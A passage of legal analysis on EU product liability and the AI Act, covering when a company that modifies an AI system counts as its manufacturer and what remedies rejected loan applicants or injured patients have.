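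Under Article 4(18) of the directive, the test for a substantial modification depends first on the relevant product safety rules. For AI, these could be the General Product Safety Regulation (the EU's fallback law for consumer products) or the AI Act. Under the Regulation, a change counts only if it alters the hazard or increases the risk, a requirement the AI Act doesn't expressly contain.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that the AI Act's definition should decide. Their paper is mainly about modified general-purpose models, but this argument also covers AI systems. They regard the AI Act as the more specific safety law, which takes precedence where the two overlap, and they see no sense in using one test for AI inside a consumer product and another for all other AI. They conclude that a new provider under the Act should also be a new manufacturer under the directive.

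Using the same definition is sensible because a company could then answer both questions with one analysis, but the two roles would still not match completely. Hacker and Holweg note that the directive's other conditions must also be met, including the one about making the product available, although their conclusion omits this. A lender that becomes a provider by using an unchanged office agent for credit scoring has not modified the product, so it is doubtful that the directive would treat it as the manufacturer.

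Rejected borrowers gain little from the directive because it covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, but not wrongful refusals or discrimination. It matters more for products such as the hospital pump. If a company removes the step in which a nurse confirms the dose and sells the modified pumps to clinics, a patient who receives an overdose could sue that company as the manufacturer. The company would not be liable for a defect in a part that its modification didn't affect, such as a faulty battery. Bauer points out that the directive also gives claimants access to evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

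National law is more promising for the bank's applicants. Hacker and Holweg explain that some countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, allow claims for damages when somebody breaches a law that protects individual interests. They think the AI Act is clearly such a law because it aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. But courts may examine each duty separately, and none has yet ruled on Article 26. If courts decide that Article 26 protects individual interests, an applicant could sue the bank as a deployer, without showing that it had become the provider.

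The applicant would still have to prove that the missing review caused the loss. If officers catch only half of the wrongful refusals they see, a wrongly rejected applicant would have had a 50% chance of getting the loan under full review, and many courts require more than that. A discrimination claim avoids part of this difficulty because, according to Hacker and Holweg, liability is strict, so the applicant doesn't have to prove fault or a breach of the AI Act.
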